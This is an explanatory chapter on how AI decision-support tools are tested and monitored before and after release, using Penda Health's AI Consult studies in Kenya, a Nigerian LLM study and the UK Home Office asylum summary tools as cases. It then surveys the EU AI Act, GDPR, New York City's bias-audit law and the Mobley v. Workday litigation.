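If the benefits office wants to introduce the tool that summarised Rosa Lima's file, it can start with silent running, also called shadow mode. The tool processes live files, but officials do not see the results. Reviewers compare the summaries with the files, and engineers check whether the software can handle scanned letters and busy mornings. Nobody acts on the summaries at this stage, so a bad one can't hurt a claimant, but the office also can't measure automation bias or time saved.

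In a pilot, a small group of officials uses the tool on real claims. This exposes practical problems, such as summaries that arrive after the official has decided. Pilots are weak evidence of safety because they are small and participants often get extra help. An error that affects one claim in 1,000 has about a 26% chance of appearing at least once in a pilot of 300 claims.

A controlled trial compares officials who have the tool with officials who do not. If the tool is assigned at random, the two groups should be similar in other ways, so a clear difference in results is probably due to the tool. Trials often randomize officials rather than claims, because an official who has learned something from the tool will still know it when deciding a claim without the tool. This requires more claims, since those decided by the same official tend to resemble each other. Even a good trial measures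 only the average effect of one version of the tool, and it can easily miss rare harms.

In a staged release, offices start using the tool in waves, so a serious fault affects only the first wave. The offices still waiting serve as a comparison group, and the comparison is more reliable if a lottery sets the order. Monitoring continues for as long as the tool is in use. It can detect changes that no earlier test could, such as a new application form that causes the model to make errors, or officials who check less as they get used to the tool. But it usually lacks a comparison group, so it can be hard to tell whether a rise in refusals comes from the tool or from a change in the law.

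The office also has to plan for withdrawing the tool. It has to decide who can switch it off and what evidence would justify doing so, and its staff must still be able to work without it.

### AI Consult, version 1

Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has taken its AI Consult tool through most of these stages. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most of Penda's patients. Researchers have studied two versions of the tool, and the results are easy to confuse.

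In Version 1, which started in February 2024, a clinician could click a button to have GPT-4o comment on the notes for the current visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda's own team audited 100 early cases and found no unsafe advice.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable review by an outside panel of Kenyan physicians, who examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The physicians judged that 99% of the responses followed local guidelines, but found potentially harmful advice in 115 records (7.8%), including 37 with major safety concerns. Some mistakes came from a lack of local knowledge. The model read "FGC", a note that a patient was in fair general condition, as "female genital circumcision", and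 it flagged an oxygen level that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

Of the 115 pieces of harmful advice, 67 reached the clinicians' final notes, 25 in full and 42 in part. The physicians also found safety concerns in 547 of the notes that clinicians had written before consulting the tool. The tool's advice reduced the risk in 118 of these cases, or 8.0% of all records. The paper's abstract describes the risk as "fully mitigated" in all 118, but the detailed results list it as fully mitigated in 67 and partly mitigated in 51.

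Clinicians seem to have adopted 58% of the harmful advice, while the tool reduced the risk in only 22% of the cases that needed it. The real gap is probably smaller. The researchers re-examined the major cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changed nothing could then appear to have adopted harmful advice.

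The difference between the two reviews is unlikely to be due to chance. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, an audit of 100 would have about a 0.03% chance of finding none. If Penda's team counted only major concerns, which the panel found in 2.5% of responses, that chance would rise to about 8%. Individual judgement also affected the panel's results, since one physician was responsible for 10 of the 37 major cases.

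Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm. But the review had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients did better or worse than they would have without the tool.

### AI Consult, version 2

Clinicians often forgot the button or ignored the advice, so Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025. Version 2, which also used GPT-4o, checked the notes automatically whenever a clinician finished a section such as the diagnosis. A green tick meant no concern, and a yellow bell marked optional advice. If a red warning appeared, the clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing.

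Korom and colleagues studied the new version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda gave it to a random half of the clinicians in 15 clinics. It also ran for the other half but hid its warnings, so the researchers knew which ones those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and employed several of the authors.

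From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. Both rates are high, and the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error.

The tool made little difference in February, the first month. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which was not statistically significant. Clinicians who could see the red warnings left them unresolved almost as often as those who could not, in 35–40% of visits. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool responded too slowly when many people used it at once. They made it faster, coached clinicians and told each clinician how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits "left in red" then fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other.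 The median consultation lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

The "left in red" rate is convenient for monitoring because software can calculate it for every visit, but it measures agreement with the tool, not quality of care. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis and in 21% of those that ended with a green tick. If managers reward clinicians for a low rate, some may write whatever gets a green tick. LLM ratings of care have a similar weakness. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% drop in treatment errors, while the physicians' ratings showed a 13% drop. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that an LLM rates highly.

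Staff also filed 12 patient safety reports, seven of them about patients in the group with the tool. None described advice that created a new danger. Two patients had died. One was an infant seen early in the study, when red warnings did not always appear on the screen. The other was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the comparison group. The tool, running silently, had raised several red warnings about this patient that nobody saw. Because silent running can leave serious warnings unread, an office that uses it should decide beforehand whether someone will read the most serious ones on the same day.

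### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest test of AI Consult, a trial that measured patient outcomes. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without version 2. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

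The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency care or a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know each patient's group decided which cases counted as failures. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the result reverses and favors the tool. The adjusted odds ratio is 0.77, so the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The reversal may be due to the uneven spread of the two groups across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If failure rates differ between clinics, the raw percentages partly reflect those differences. The adjusted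 comparison is fairer, but its range of uncertainty runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, the value for no effect. The tool's effect could be anywhere from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The trial was inconclusive because the researchers had planned it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. By the usual sample-size formula, they would have needed more than 50,000 patients to detect a fall of one fifth.

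Clinicians' notes improved with the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that a clinician recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds for an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Correct use of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not change measurably. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42.

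### Why the three results are compatible

| Study | Version | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record review, 2024 | 1 | None | Harmful advice | Found in 7.8% of responses |
| Quality study, early 2025 | 2 | Clinicians without the tool | Treatment errors visible in the notes | 13% fewer |
| Randomised trial, mid-2025 | 2 | Clinicians without the tool | Treatment failure within 14 days | No clear difference |

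A tool that sometimes gives harmful advice can still reduce total errors if it prevents more than it causes. Penda also changed the tool between the first study and the second.

Reducing errors can make little difference to patients over two weeks, since most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. If treatment failures fell in proportion to treatment errors, a 13% reduction would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.75%. This would mean two or three fewer failures per 1,000 patients, a difference far too small for this trial to detect. The trial's results are therefore consistent with either a modest benefit or no benefit.

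In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her catch a baby's heart defect. Individual successes like this one show how the tool can help, but not how often it does.

Some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and the physicians in the quality study saw only the notes.

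### The Nigerian study

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025. A health worker with a three-year diploma saw each patient, drafted a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and revised the plan. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The LLM's advice never affected anyone's treatment, so the study measures the quality of the plans, not patients' health.

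After seeing the feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said that the LLM helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and this share was 0.9 percentage points lower after the feedback, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Plans that left out a needed medicine became slightly less common, but useless tests rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

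Academic doctors who read only the written records of 59 patients found that the share of plans with an error was 16 percentage points lower after the feedback. Physicians who had met the same patients found a drop of about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Abaluck and colleagues had chosen these patients because their plans seemed especially harmful or had changed a lot, so the figures do not represent all patients. The academic doctors may have been right, since they had more training and gave the LLM more credit for its advice on high blood pressure.

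After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer laboratory tests for malaria that turned out to be unnecessary, but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

The study also raises doubts about human review. Health workers followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations but were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

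These results suggest that the 13% reduction in treatment errors at Penda may overstate how much care improved there. They do not refute the Kenyan results, because the Nigerian health workers had different training and received feedback only after drafting a complete plan. Positive surveys are even weaker evidence of better care. All the Penda clinicians who answered a survey about AI Consult said that it improved their care, and the health workers in Kano said much the same.

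### The Home Office pilot

Britain's Home Office tested its asylum tools much less thoroughly. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of two tools between May and December 2024. One summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, and the other searches the government's information about claimants' home countries.

The summary pilot covered 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. In the separate pilot of the search tool, officials saved 37 minutes per case. The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions and found that about the same proportion met its standards with and without each tool.

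However, technical specialists read every summary before officials could use it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The result on decision quality therefore applies to checked summaries, but the Home Office planned to use the tool without this check. In a full release, the faulty 9% would reach the officials. The 23 minutes also exclude the specialists' time.

The evidence had other weaknesses. The Home Office chose units that were available rather than typical, and participants recorded their own times. Only 26 people answered the survey about the summary tool, and 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Some complained that the summaries gave no references to the transcript, which made them harder to check. Officials said in interviews that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of what influences their decisions.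 The Home Office acknowledged most of these limits and recommended continuous monitoring and a full evaluation after any release.

### The release and what followed

The search tool was available to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. Both use GPT-4o. Open Rights Group is a digital-rights organisation that campaigns to ban AI in immigration decisions. Its findings deserve attention because they come from ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and freedom-of-information requests, but its interpretation is that of an opponent.

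The main finding of the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* is that errors were more common in live use than in the pilot. It reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Of these, 22% failed a first assessment, and 30 of the 56 examined at a second stage also failed. Those 30 are 15% of the whole sample. Both the 22% and the 15% are above the pilot's 9%, but it is unclear what counted as a failure, so part of the increase could come from stricter marking.

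Open Rights Group also objects that 203 summaries are only 0.3% of an estimated 70,000, but the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the share of cases it covers. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the true first-stage failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%, which is precise enough to show a serious problem. The sample is too small to assess less common languages or rule out rare errors. A language spoken by 2% of claimants would appear in about four of the summaries. Even if the specialists had found no life-threatening errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 1,000 cases.

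The group's statement that the summaries have "no quality assurance" seems too strong, because the group also describes 203 checks. It would be fairer to say that nobody systematically checks summaries before officials use them, whereas specialists did so in the pilot.

It also questions whether the tools save time. Since April 2026, the Home Office has made about 42% fewer initial asylum decisions a month than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision has risen by 29%. These figures do not show that the tools slowed anyone down, since staffing, policy and the mix of cases could all have changed, but they do not support the pilot's promised savings either. If the Home Office had released the summary tool to some units a few months before others, it could have compared the two groups.

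### The legal opinion and the government's replies

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) is a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned and published in March 2026. The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote it, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. In Open Rights Group's summary, they conclude that the Home Office is probably acting unlawfully by not following the AI Playbook, the government's guidance on using AI safely, and by not meeting its domestic and international obligations. They also see a possible breach of data protection law if claimants cannot correct inaccurate summaries, and doubt that the tools comply with public bodies' duty to consider equality. This is the view of lawyers hired by a campaign group, not a court ruling, but claimants could use its arguments to challenge refusals.

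Ministers reply that people make the decisions. In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Alex Norris said that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions. Officials can report errors in the search tool to a dedicated inbox. If they do read everything, the summary's errors matter less, because they can notice when it contradicts the transcript. But the time saving must then come from navigating a long transcript faster, and an official under pressure to decide more claims has a reason to skip some of the reading.

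Norris gave this answer on 28 April 2026, the day after the summary tool became operational, and said that the tool's continuing evaluation was still "being set out". So the Home Office released the tool before it finished planning how to monitor it, a year after its own evaluation recommended monitoring in the early stages. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that another minister, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the department had stopped testing the search tool.

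The UK's independent borders inspector may examine the Home Office's OpenAI-based asylum tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) summarises a *WIRED* report that the inspector had asked Open Rights Group for information while planning next year's inspections. In 2025, the inspector found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools varied. The Home Office told *WIRED* that it regularly monitors performance and will publish updated evaluations.

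Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. Its case would be stronger if anyone knew how often officials make comparable mistakes when they work from a 50-page transcript without a summary. Specialists could measure this by checking officials' own notes against the same standard. Until then, the high failure rate justifies at least bringing back the pilot's check on every summary. This would use up some of the time saved, but officials would still have the tool.

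### What monitoring needs

Monitoring depends on a clear definition of an error. For a benefits summary, a material error could be one that changes, invents or omits a fact the decision depends on. Lima's 500 metres would count, but a misspelt street name would not. Two reviewers should apply the definition separately to some of the same files, because the Kenyan studies show how much experts can disagree. The office should also keep the definition fixed, or re-mark older files when it changes, so that a change in definition isn't mistaken for a rise in errors.

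The sample must be random, since the files that officials choose to report are unlikely to be typical. To compare groups, the office also needs enough files from each one. It could check 100 files that began in English and 100 that began in another language, then weight the results by each group's share of all claims. If 90% of claims are in English with an error rate of 5%, and the other 10% have a rate of 15%, the overall rate is

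0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%

The simple average of the two rates, 10%, would overstate the office's overall rate. The office should also report the two rates separately.

Incident reports can reveal a dangerous failure that a small random sample would miss, but they are nearly useless for estimating an error rate. At Penda, staff filed 12 safety reports for almost 40,000 visits, while physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits they rated. Each report should include the model version, the input, the output and what the official did with it, so that someone can reproduce the fault.

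The person a decision is about may be the best source of error reports. Lima knows that she said "on good days", but an official reading the transcript that omits those words cannot know it. She can report the omission only if the office tells her that it used software and shows her the result. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office does not tell asylum claimants when AI has summarised their interviews.

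A change of model should trigger new tests, even if the product keeps its name. Penda designed AI Consult to switch easily between models, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their trial results as a benchmark for one point in time. Developers have released far more capable models since GPT-4o, so keeping an old model means forgoing those improvements. An office can run the new model silently beside the old one on the same files and compare the errors case by case. A lower error count is not enough, because the new model might correct ten spelling mistakes but introduce one false medical fact. Changes to the instructions, the transcription software or the application form need the same check.

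Finally, the office needs a rule for stopping that it writes before release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the tool. Suppose it accepts a material error rate of 9% and checks 200 random summaries a month. It would expect 18 errors, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.09 × 0.91) ≈ 4

A reasonable rule is to pause the tool if reviewers find 27 or more failures, which is just over two standard deviations above the expected number. If the true failure rate is still 9%, chance alone will trigger a pause in about 2% of months. If the rate has risen to 15%, a single month's check will detect the rise about three times in four. The Home Office's sample of 203 summaries had 30 failures by the lower count and about 45 by the higher one. Either count would have triggered the rule if the Home Office's specialists defined failure as they had in the pilot.

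Over a year of monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly a quarter. An alarm should therefore lead to a pause and a larger sample before anyone withdraws the tool for good. Some errors are too serious to leave until the next monthly check. A single invented criminal conviction in an asylum summary, for instance, could justify pausing the tool immediately.

Someone other than the manager who promised the savings should have the power to act on the rule. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the study. An office that withdraws a tool because of a fault also has to find and reopen the decisions the fault may have affected, so it needs to have kept a record of which files the tool processed.

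## What the law requires before and after use

An office with a backlog has little reason to adopt a strict stopping rule or pay for regular checks, so protecting people like Rosa Lima depends partly on what the law requires of the office. Legislators have used bans, approval before use, impact assessments, bias audits, human oversight, notices and liability for harm. Several of the most demanding duties are not yet in force as of December 2026.

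### The EU's postponed rules

The broadest of these laws is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It bans a few practices and sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, emergency triage, policing and asylum. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must test it, manage its risks, document it and ensure that it keeps logs. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works.

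These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Most bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for Annex III systems, such as hiring and benefits tools | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
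| Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

According to the amendment's preamble, the burden on companies was heavier than expected because technical standards were late and national authorities had not set up their systems for checking compliance.

A high-risk system already in use before the duties take effect is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design stays the same. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. It is unclear whether replacing the LLM inside a product counts as a significant change, although a new model can make quite different errors.

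The Act also exempts some Annex III systems that do not pose a significant risk, for instance because they only prepare material for a human assessment. A vendor might argue that the tool that summarised Lima's file only does this. The exemption does not cover profiling, which means automatically evaluating things like a person's health or behaviour, so a tool that rated her fitness for work would not qualify. As with the "principal basis" test in US policy, the organisation with the most to gain decides first whether the strict rules apply. Under the Act this is the provider, which must document its assessment before release and register the system. Authorities can ask to see the assessment.

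### Bans

The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or face, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer in the EU may not use software that judges from an applicant's voice whether she is nervous. The ban does not cover software that draws the same conclusion from her written answers, because text is not biometric data. The Act also forbids some kinds of social scoring, and using a personality profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime.

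A company that breaks one of the EU AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement started in August 2026, so it is too early to judge their effect. Bans suit practices that would be wrong even if the software worked perfectly. They are of little use against a summarising tool, because the same tool may be helpful in one office and harmful in another.

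### Approval before use

High-risk systems must pass a "conformity assessment" before sale in the EU. For nearly all the Annex III uses relevant here, the provider carries out this assessment itself and signs a declaration. No authority has to approve a hiring or benefits tool in advance, even after December 2027.

The rules for medical software come closer to requiring real approval. European law on medical devices already requires an independent body to certify most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. One condition of the exemption is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, but it does not cover how much professionals check in practice.

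### Impact assessments

In an impact assessment, an organisation writes down, before it uses a system, whom the system could harm and what it will do about that harm. The European Commission's *Article 27* sets out the AI Act's version, the fundamental rights impact assessment, and requires it of public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services and housing among these public services. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants does not have to do an assessment.

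According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment must describe the system's intended use and how often and for how long the organisation will use it. It must also identify the people affected, the likely harms, the arrangements for human oversight and the plan if something goes wrong. The organisation must update the assessment when circumstances change. These requirements start in December 2027 with the other high-risk rules.

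Organisations in the EU and the UK already have a similar duty under data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, and its British counterpart require an assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people. One example they give is extensive automated evaluation that feeds into decisions with legal effects. Organisations do not have to publish these assessments, so their quality is hard to judge from outside.

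British public bodies must also consider how their actions affect equality. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty by never trying to establish whether its facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret, but the court held that the force could not pass its duty to a supplier. Barristers raised the same duty in their opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools. An agency that buys a language system therefore needs either the vendor's test results or the means to run its own paired audit.

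US federal agencies must follow the OMB memorandum of April 2025. For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if it would seriously obstruct critical work. The memorandum gives people like Lima no right to sue an agency that ignores it. Brookings found that the 2025 inventories lacked safeguard information for most high-impact uses in operation. Those inventories predate the deadline, so they show how much agencies still had to do but not whether they complied in time.

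### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first US city to require bias audits of hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

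A tool cannot fail the audit, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool. Publishing it would, however, give rejected candidates useful evidence for a lawsuit. The law does not require figures for age or disability. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, and the study of pymetrics showed how combining different jobs can hide low ratios.

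The city's definition of a covered tool leaves a larger gap. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and so publish nothing. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the rest broke the law, because some used no such tool and others may have concluded that theirs was exempt.

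The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three quarters of the test calls made by the comptroller's auditors. The department checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

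Two complaints are poor evidence that employers behave well, since a candidate who never received a notice has no reason to complain. The law's record reflects weak enforcement and a narrow definition more than the value of audits. Companies that did publish audits at least had to calculate the ratios.

European organisations have had difficulty measuring racial bias because it usually requires data on race, which the GDPR treats as sensitive. The AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. In 2026, the European Union extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. A benefits office can now more easily compare groups to check whether its tool fails more often for Portuguese speakers of a particular ethnic origin.

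### Human oversight

Article 22 of the GDPR, the oldest of the current duties, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions when the person explicitly consents, when a contract needs such a decision, or when a law authorises it. Even then, the person can generally give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

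The article applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it would protect almost nobody if a glance from an official were enough to avoid it. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's claim that staff had properly reviewed decisions to shut drivers out of the app, and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, the customer would be unprotected, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not be required to.

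A similar argument could apply to a vendor whose tool ranks job applicants for an employer that interviews only the top few. It is harder to extend to Lima's summary, which contains no score or prediction. And her caseworker did make a decision, though a badly informed one, so a court might well find that Article 22 did not apply.

The UK loosened its version of the rule in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically for a wider range of reasons, as long as they inform the person and let them object and get human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as medical records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so these rules should still apply when a person approves the system's output without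 considering it.

The California privacy agency's rules define human involvement more precisely. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the business must treat the decision as automated. Businesses already using such systems for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Under a separate California law, in force since January 2025, only a qualified health professional may refuse treatment as not medically necessary. Medicare's prior-approval pilot has a comparable rule for denials.

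From December 2027, the AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and to make overseers aware of automation bias. This improves on rules that require only a signature. But awareness of this bias has done little to stop people from following wrong advice, and none of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

### Notice and explanation

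People can contest a decision only if they know about it and have some idea of the reasons. Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and using complicated software does not excuse them.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this means in a February 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to a clear account of how the agency had used her data to reach the result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the outcome could be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show them to the regulator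 or the court, which then decides how much the person can see.

This standard is hard to meet with an LLM because the model's explanation of its reasoning may leave out what affected the answer. A company could change one fact, rerun the system several times since its answers vary, and report the results.

The AI Act adds a right to explanation for decisions based on high-risk systems, even if a person took part in the decision. *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a start date of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus kept that date but postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The right therefore probably has no practical effect before December 2027, though no court has settled the question.

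In May 2026, Colorado legislators replaced the state's 2024 AI act with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. In March, HR Dive (2026) had reported that the 2024 act would take effect at the end of June and require employers to take "reasonable care" against discrimination by high-risk AI. The new law drops that duty and instead requires notices, reasons for unfavourable decisions, and a chance to correct wrong data and ask for human review. From the same day, California's privacy rules will require notices, access to information about how a system reached its result and, in many cases, a way to opt out.

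### Liability afterwards

Ordinary discrimination law applies to software even though it doesn't mention it. In the United States, job applicants can sue over "disparate impact", which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice rejects one group disproportionately. They do not have to prove intent. In race and sex cases, the employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The employer can still lose if the applicants show that an equally good, less discriminatory alternative existed.

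The federal government has largely stopped bringing such cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the disparate-impact theory to enforce civil rights laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports. The order did not repeal the laws, so private lawsuits and state agencies have become more important. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's employment law covers automated systems. They require employers to keep the relevant records for four years and treat whether an employer has tested for bias as relevant evidence. According to Mills, Connecticut has since October 2026 barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

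EU equality law also covers indirect discrimination. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest it, the employer has to prove that none occurred. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so they could help a patient injured by defective medical software, but they would not compensate someone for a lost job or benefit.

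All these routes can be hard to use in practice because people may not know that a system was involved. Few people have sued over hiring software, and experts attribute this partly to applicants not knowing when employers use it, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important US case so far concerns whether a company that makes screening software can be liable as well as the employer that uses it. Workday sells human-resources software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023. He had applied for 80 to 100 jobs with employers that he believed used Workday's screening tools, and was rejected every time.

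Mobley first argued that Workday was an "employment agency", which federal law covers separately. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco rejected this because an agency finds jobs for people, and Mobley had found the openings himself. He then argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent. US discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents, and an earlier appeals ruling had held an agent liable where an employer had delegated to it functions that employers traditionally perform.

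Lin accepted this theory in July 2024. In the order, quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Lin distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way" from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Mobley had alleged the second kind. Before the hearing, Lin had asked who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. Without the agency theory, possibly nobody would be liable, since the employers might not know and the vendor would not be their agent. Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but allowed him to revive it if evidence emerged.

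In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. The legal standard at this stage is low. Workday had warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin answered that an accusation of widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice from those affected. In March 2026 Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law protects applicants as well as employees.

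The ruling of 22 June 2026 extended the case under Californian law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday wanted its liability to depend on its customers' liability. Lin held that under state law an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities such as hiring. Because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its Californian headquarters, the state's law can also apply when the applicant and the job are outside California.

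Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the tools penalise disabled people through indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. A claim of bias against Asian American applicants failed because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. Lin also struck out a new claim that Workday was liable as an employer for how it screened its own staff.

None of these rulings decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. A judge considering a motion to dismiss decides whether the alleged conduct, if it occurred, would break the law. Other courts are free to reject the agency theory. Workday calls the claims false and says its tools make no hiring decisions, assess only qualifications and undergo rigorous testing for harm to protected groups.

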